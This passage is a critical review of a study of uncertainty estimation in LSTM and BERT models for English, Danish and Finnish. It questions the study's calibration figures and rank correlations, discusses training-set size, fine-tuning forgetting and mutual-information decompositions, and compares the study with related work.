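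3. The average shortfall of confidence from 1 is therefore at most .54 × .05 + .46 × .525 = .27.
4. The average shortfall of accuracy from 1 is .21. The gap between accuracy and confidence cannot exceed the two shortfalls together, so ECE is at most .27 + .21 = .48.

The printed value is .77. The pattern across models is also odd, because English ECE falls as set size falls. From the widest sets to the narrowest, ECE is 77.95, 77.92, 77.66, 77.11 and 77.02, while accuracy is .79, .45, .59, .81 and .79. It is unclear what this number measures, but it seems to depend slightly on how widely a model spreads its probability and hardly at all on accuracy.

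The error goes the other way for the Finnish Variational LSTM. Its sets hold 1.35 labels on average, so by the same reasoning its mean confidence is at least .78. Its accuracy is .27, so its ECE should be at least 51%, but the printed figure is 6.65%. The table also gives these sets 97% coverage, but they can include the right answer at most 62% of the time, because the top label is right 27% of the time and at most 35% of the sets hold a second label. Ulmer and colleagues name this model among those that are "confidently correct". One possible explanation is that accuracy and coverage were computed on different tokens, for instance if only one of them leaves out padding. That could not explain the English figures, because each English query has just one label.

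The set sizes of the plain LSTM and the ensemble are also hard to reconcile. In English, the plain LSTM needs 144 labels to reach 95% and the ensemble needs 4.27. Ulmer and colleagues take this as a sign that the plain LSTM spreads its probability over many classes while the ensemble does not, but averaging cannot make probabilities more concentrated. If the top 143 labels hold less than 95% in each of ten networks, no 143 labels can hold 95% in their average, so an ensemble of such networks would also need at least 144. The same contradiction appears in Danish (19.00 and 1.62) and Finnish (16.00 and 3.46). The ensemble's members share the plain LSTM's settings, so the most likely cause is a difference in how the code obtains the two models' probabilities.

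The BERT models are not clearly better on adaptive calibration error (ACE) either. On Danish news, ACE is .16 for the plain LSTM, .18 for the ensemble, .19 for DDU BERT and .20 for Variational BERT. The gap widens on the tweets, where the two LSTM models score .10 and .13 and the two BERTs score .21 and .22. In Finnish, DDU BERT's ACE of .33 is the second worst of the eight models. DDU BERT has a clear lead only in English, with .00 against .09 for the ensemble.

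The size of the ACE values is also a concern. If the calculation includes every probability, ACE cannot exceed 2 divided by the number of labels, because the predicted probabilities and the true label frequencies each add up to 1. With 150 intents the limit is .013, yet the plain LSTM has an ACE of .49. A value that high is possible only if the calculation leaves out small probabilities. The paper's definition mentions a threshold but doesn't give its value. Ulmer's thesis drops ACE from the table and keeps ECE.

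The released code's documentation does not give the cause. The README, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *nlp-uncertainty-zoo*, lists a separate file for evaluating calibration. It describes the package's tests as rudimentary and limited to checking that outputs have consistent shapes, so a function that returned a wrong calibration error in the right shape would pass. Shared evaluation code can reduce this risk. *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025), a general library for uncertainty estimation in deep learning, provides standardised evaluation criteria and pre-trained, benchmarked models.

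### What does a negative sequence τ mean?

In Danish and Finnish, sequence τ is negative for every model with competitive task scores. On Danish text, it is −.19 on ID data and −.28 on OOD data for the ensemble, −.24 and −.38 for DDU BERT, and −.35 and −.41 for Variational BERT. The only models with positive values, SNGP BERT in both languages and the Variational and Bayesian LSTMs in Finnish, failed at the task. SNGP BERT has the best values on Danish, .29 on ID data and .44 on OOD data.

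Ulmer and colleagues' definition implies that a negative value means the model is more uncertain about sentences on which its loss is lower, but they write that it means the opposite.

The negative values are most likely bad results, so the sentence is probably wrong. It would be correct if the scores measured confidence, as the paper's section on metrics states, but then the positive token τ values would be bad results and the table's arrows, which mark higher values as better, would point the wrong way. The README at Ecosyste.ms also supports the table's reading, since it tells contributors to write metrics that give higher scores for more uncertainty.

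Ulmer's thesis repeats the sentence but adds that this is the opposite of the desired outcome and of the trend for tokens. It suggests that a few token scores distort the sentence averages. The English results partly fit this explanation, because they involve no averaging over tokens and sequence τ is between .57 and .87. However, using the highest token score instead of the average gave similar results, so averaging is probably not the only cause. Another possible cause is that the code combines losses and uncertainties differently. If it summed one and averaged the other, sentence length would affect only one of the two rankings.

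These are each model's best values, so choosing another metric would not have helped. If the values are correct, someone who used DDU BERT's average uncertainty to choose Danish sentences for review would tend to start with the ones that least needed it.

### Comparison with other studies

Ulmer and colleagues note that the ensemble's strong performance agrees with earlier machine-learning research outside NLP. They also cite two studies, from 2020 and 2021, that found low calibration errors in pre-trained language models. Their own results add little to that evidence because of the problems with ECE and ACE.

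Van Landeghem and colleagues' 2022 text-classification benchmark covers more tasks that assign one label to a whole text, but they are all in English, and the selection of models is different. It therefore cannot confirm or refute the Danish result on which the case for LSTMs depends. Its results, too, are difficult to replicate exactly, since the accompanying code, *uncertainty-bench* (Van Landeghem, 2021), comes with a notice that its current output differs slightly from the published results.

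## Does more training data make the uncertainty estimates better?

As the Danish training set grew, the BERT models became better at telling tweets from news, but their uncertainty became a poorer guide to their errors within the tweets. Ulmer and colleagues write in their abstract that the quality of uncertainty estimates "can surprisingly suffer with more data". This describes only the second finding, and there is little evidence for it.

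### Better at spotting tweets, worse at ranking errors

With more Danish sentences, DDU BERT and Variational BERT improved in macro F1, AUROC and AUPR. The LSTMs trained from scratch changed little, though the ensemble gained more than the others. SNGP BERT also got better at separating in-distribution from out-of-distribution text, mostly when uncertainty was measured by predictive entropy or maximum probability.

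Ulmer and colleagues tracked Kendall's τ, the rank correlation between uncertainty and loss, on the Danish tweets during training. For DDU BERT, it dipped and then recovered for both tokens and whole sequences, and the models with the least training data reached the highest values. The LSTMs showed a similar pattern, but only for sequences.

Both findings can hold at once, because AUROC compares tweets with news while τ compares tweets with each other. Suppose two news items have uncertainties of .2 and .3. A model trained on little data assigns .1, .25 and .6 to three tweets with low, medium and high loss. It ranks the tweets perfectly (τ = 1), but its AUROC is only .5, because the tweet has the higher uncertainty in three of the six tweet-news pairs. A model trained on more data assigns .7, .6 and .5 to the same tweets, whose losses are in the same order, so its AUROC is 1 but its τ is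 −1.

Results in the other two languages give little support for a general rule. In English, most models stayed about the same between 10,000 and 15,000 queries. Only Variational BERT got worse with more data, in both task performance and uncertainty estimation. Ulmer and colleagues suspect that 10,000 queries are enough for most models and that this one overfits. Its accuracy also varies widely between runs, so the decline may be due to chance. In Finnish, AUROC and AUPR hardly changed, and DDU BERT's token τ improved with more data, which is the reverse of the Danish pattern. It is unclear from the description of the Finnish result whether the gain holds on OOD text.

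The size of the Danish effect is hard to judge because the results for the smaller training sets appear only in plots, without printed values or significance tests between sizes. In an appendix, Ulmer and colleagues acknowledge that the token-level differences between sizes are harder to make out across all the models and could come from variation between runs. For sequences, they found either similar correlations at all sizes or higher ones with less data. But sequence τ is generally negative, so "higher" may only mean closer to zero. The paper says more data "seems to decrease" the quality of the estimates on OOD text, but Ulmer's later thesis drops the hedge and says it "paradoxically decreases" it.

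A high τ can also be a sign that a model has learned little. In the training plots, SNGP BERT has the highest token τ, although it mostly failed at the task. Some other models start with a high correlation that falls as they fit the training data. A BERT model trained on 1,000 sentences is worse at the task than one trained on 4,000, which may partly explain its higher τ.

### Equal training steps, unequal repetition

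Ulmer and colleagues fixed the number of training steps for each language and model family, regardless of training set size. The BERT models got enough steps for 20 passes through the full corpus, and the LSTMs enough for 55, so models with smaller training sets were trained on each sentence more often. The table gives the resulting number of passes, which doesn't apply to the English Bayesian LSTM because its training was shortened.

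| | Training sequences | Passes, BERT models | Passes, LSTMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 15,000 | 20 | 55 |
| | 12,500 | 24 | 66 |
| | 10,000 | 30 | 83 |
| Danish | 4,000 | 22 | 60 |
| | 2,000 | 44 | 121 |
| | 1,000 | 88 | 241 |
| Finnish | 10,000 | 24 | 67 |
| | 7,500 | 33 | 90 |
| | 5,000 | 49 | 134 |

If every model made 20 passes through its own training set, the model trained on the smallest Danish set would get a quarter as many updates as the one trained on the largest, and undertraining could look like an effect of scarce data. The fixed schedule avoids this but introduces a different confound, because seeing the same 1,000 sentences 88 times encourages memorisation. Someone who really had only 1,000 sentences would probably stop much earlier. The Danish comparison therefore varies how often sentences are repeated as well as how many there are.

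The tuning raises a similar problem. Ulmer and colleagues searched for good settings on the full training sets, with 80 trials for LSTM-based models and 30 for BERT-based ones, and reused the best settings at every training-set size. This keeps the runs comparable and prevents the effects of poor settings from being mistaken for poor uncertainty estimation, but a user with little data could not tune this way. The results could be biased in either direction, because the settings were chosen using more data than such a user would have but may regularise a small training set too weakly.

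Some of the listed settings also look odd. DDU BERT's learning rate is .00006 in Danish, .0018 in Finnish and .0031 in English, although the stated search range ends at .001. Either the list contains errors or the Finnish and English models were trained with learning rates about 30 and 50 times the Danish one. A difference that large would matter for the study's proposed explanation of its Danish result.

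### Does fine-tuning erase useful features?

Ulmer and colleagues speculate that fine-tuning makes a pre-trained model gradually forget features that would have raised its uncertainty on unfamiliar text. A network trained from scratch has no such features to lose, which might explain why the effect looked smaller for the LSTMs.

Several of the study's results fit this conjecture poorly. If the BERT models had lost the features that distinguish unfamiliar text, their AUROC on the tweets should have fallen with more data, but it rose. All the Danish BERT models of one type also went through the same number of updates, so those trained on more data did not have longer to forget. More varied sentences could still push the weights further from their starting point, but the study doesn't measure this. On sequences, the LSTMs also did best with the least data and the ensemble got worse as the data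 grew, which forgetting cannot explain.

The learning rates, if correct, also cast some doubt on the conjecture. A higher rate should change the pre-trained features more, but at the largest training sizes, DDU BERT's token τ drops by more than half between ID and OOD text in Danish and by only a third in Finnish, where the learning rate was far higher. The two tasks differ, so this evidence is weak.

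Later work confirms part of the idea, that fine-tuning can destroy information useful for recognising unfamiliar text. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*, compared detectors built on RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, before and after fine-tuning. Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) made a similar comparison in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* Both studies used the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a text's features lie from the nearest class centre, relative to their usual spread. The table gives the AUROC.

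| Comparison | What changes in the OOD text | Pre-trained features | Fine-tuned features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, average of four pairs | Source and style | .93 | .72 |
| Uppaal and colleagues, two sets of film reviews | Source and style | >.99 | .89 |
| Chen and colleagues, average of four datasets | Classes | .74 | .89 |
| Uppaal and colleagues, news categories | Classes | .55 | .88 |

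Fine-tuning makes unfamiliar text harder to detect when it comes from a new domain, but easier when it belongs to classes missing from the training data. Uppaal and colleagues attribute this to how the model arranges its features. A pre-trained model places each domain in its own cluster, which makes a new domain easy to detect. Fine-tuning splits the familiar domain into clusters by class, and text from other domains ends up between them. When unfamiliar text comes from the same domain, its pre-trained features overlap with those of the familiar text, and only the split by class separates the new classes from the known ones.

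Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned RoBERTa on short film reviews and checked at intervals how well a simple classifier could tell from the model's features how long a sentence was and whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. Both became harder to recover as fine-tuning went on, and detection of longer reviews from another source also got worse. The long reviews average 230 tokens and the short ones 19, so length alone is a strong clue for telling them apart.

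Because a parallel decline does not prove causation, Chen and colleagues tested techniques that protect the pre-trained features. With its threshold set to accept 95% of familiar texts, the detector wrongly accepted 81% of texts from a new source after ordinary fine-tuning and 30% with the original features. The best protective technique, which trains the output layer before the rest of the network, reduced the error to 60%. Forgetting therefore seems to be a real cause of the decline, though a hard one to prevent.

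These detectors measure distances between features, whereas most metrics in the study by Ulmer and colleagues use the predicted probabilities. He, Chen and Zhu (2023) used a measure closer to those metrics in *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to recognise whether two questions mean the same and tracked its average confidence. As training continued, its confidence rose on familiar questions, on pairs of tweets and on Wikipedia text unrelated to the task. It was always highest on the Wikipedia text, where it approached 100% after three passes through the training data.

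Before fine-tuning, the same model was fairly well calibrated at its original task, filling in hidden words. With 15% of the words hidden, its expected calibration error was between 2.7% and 7.5% on seven text collections. He et al. found that methods that preserve the pre-trained features improved calibration, especially on text from other domains. Their own method, which keeps training the model to fill in hidden words during fine-tuning, had the lowest calibration error on three tasks.

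These experiments vary how long or in what way a model is fine-tuned, not how many labelled examples it gets. For example, Uppaal and colleagues report that AUROC on one pair of datasets fell from .955 after one pass to .919 after ten. The experiments support the claim that fine-tuning erases useful features, but not that a larger training set erases more of them. Work by He and colleagues even starts from the opposite concern, that uncertainty is hard to estimate in fine-tuned models because fine-tuning data is so scarce.

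The results on distances are also relevant to DDU BERT, whose own metric measures how well a text's features fit those of the training set. If fine-tuning damages these features, the metric should get worse, and in Ulmer's study it never beat maximum probability. But Chen and colleagues found that even after fine-tuning, distances did better than maximum probability on text from a new source, with an AUROC of .72 against .65, so forgetting alone doesn't explain DDU BERT's result.

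### A theorem about text far from the training data

Ulmer and Cinà (2020) had already given a mathematical reason to distrust uncertainty estimates on unfamiliar inputs. In *Know Your Limits*, they study classifiers built from ReLU units, which output max(0, x), with a softmax at the end. They prove that if one input feature grows without limit, the uncertainty score settles at a fixed value. The argument runs as follows:

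1. A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions. Within each region it is a linear function plus a constant, f(x) = Vx + a.
2. As one feature grows, the input eventually enters a region that extends to infinity and never leaves it.
3. If the matrix V for that region has no zero entries, every logit goes to plus or minus infinity.
4. The softmax saturates, so the probabilities stop changing, and so does any uncertainty score computed from them.

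Suppose the two logits in the outermost region are 2x + 1 and 3 − x. The first label then has a probability of .73 at x = 1, .982 at x = 2 and .9991 at x = 3. The model becomes almost certain simply because the input is extreme. Ulmer and Cinà show that as a feature grows, one label's probability always goes to 1 if the feature also affects every logit differently.

The theorem covers maximum probability, predictive entropy, class variance and mutual information, and it extends to ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout if every network meets the condition. The fixed value need not be low. If half of an ensemble settles on one label and half on another, mutual information stays at .693, but it cannot keep rising as the input moves further away. Under the theorem's conditions, the Dempster-Shafer metric also approaches a fixed value, although Ulmer suggests it might avoid this problem because it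 uses logits. The metric goes to 0 if any logit goes to plus infinity, and to 1 if all logits go to minus infinity.

The proof doesn't carry over directly to the models in the NLP study. Ulmer explains that attention layers make it difficult to argue that a transformer's logits grow steadily, and that the input is a series of token embeddings, not a single list of features that can be scaled up. Because the vocabulary is finite, even a very strange tweet is a new combination of known tokens, not a point infinitely far away. Ulmer and Cinà left open whether the result holds for discrete features and for GELU, the smoother relative of ReLU that BERT uses. An LSTM's gates keep the output of each step between −1 and 1, so its logits cannot grow without limit. The theorem also doesn't involve the size of the training set, so it could not explain the Danish result even if it did apply.

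### Is most of the uncertainty in the data?

Ulmer and colleagues' third research question was how the methods differ in estimating uncertainty, so they traced uncertainty token by token through eight example sentences. The models' estimates were similar to some extent. Predictive entropy fell on punctuation and rose on sub-word pieces, the fragments a tokenizer makes from rarer words. In Danish it was also higher on some names. DDU BERT, Variational BERT and the ensembles tended to produce the highest values, while the Finnish Variational LSTM and SNGP BERT, which had failed at the task, produced almost constant values.

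The rise on sub-word pieces may come from how the study labelled them. Ulmer and colleagues gave a word's label only to its first piece and excluded the others from evaluation. If the training loss also skipped the others, as it usually does with the marker they used, the models were never trained to predict labels there. High entropy at those positions would then be a poor measure of how hard the word is.

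For the Finnish sentences, Ulmer and colleagues also split the total entropy into mutual information, which should represent model uncertainty, and a remainder that represents data uncertainty. Mutual information was low, so they conclude that much of the total uncertainty may be data uncertainty. The remainder was larger on nouns and pronouns, perhaps because so many of them could fill the same gap in a sentence. However, this explanation would suit a model that has to guess a missing word, while the Finnish models are given the word and only have to label its part of speech.

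Low mutual information shows only that a model's ten predictions are similar. If all ten are (.6, .4), the formula attributes all the uncertainty to the data. But the uncertainty may come entirely from a shortage of training examples, and more of them might move all ten predictions to (.99, .01). The risk of this error is greatest for Monte Carlo dropout, whose predictions come from variants of a single trained network.

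In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022), Wimmer, Sale and colleagues identify several inconsistencies in using mutual information to measure model uncertainty and the remaining entropy to measure data uncertainty. They also question whether the two should add up to total uncertainty. Their experiments on image tasks support the criticism. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) cites this criticism but describes the entropy-based approach as arguably still the most common.

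Suppose a model has no information about the probability of one of two labels, so every value from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. The average prediction is (.5, .5), with an entropy of .693, and the average entropy over all the plausible values is .5. Mutual information is the difference, .193. The formula therefore attributes 72% of the uncertainty to the data, although the model has no information about the label and more examples might show that it is always right or always wrong.

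The training sets of different sizes offered a more direct test of how the formula splits uncertainty. Data uncertainty should not shrink as a training set grows, so the part the formula attributes to the data should be about the same with 1,000 Danish training sentences as with 4,000. However, Ulmer and colleagues report the split only for individual Finnish sentences.
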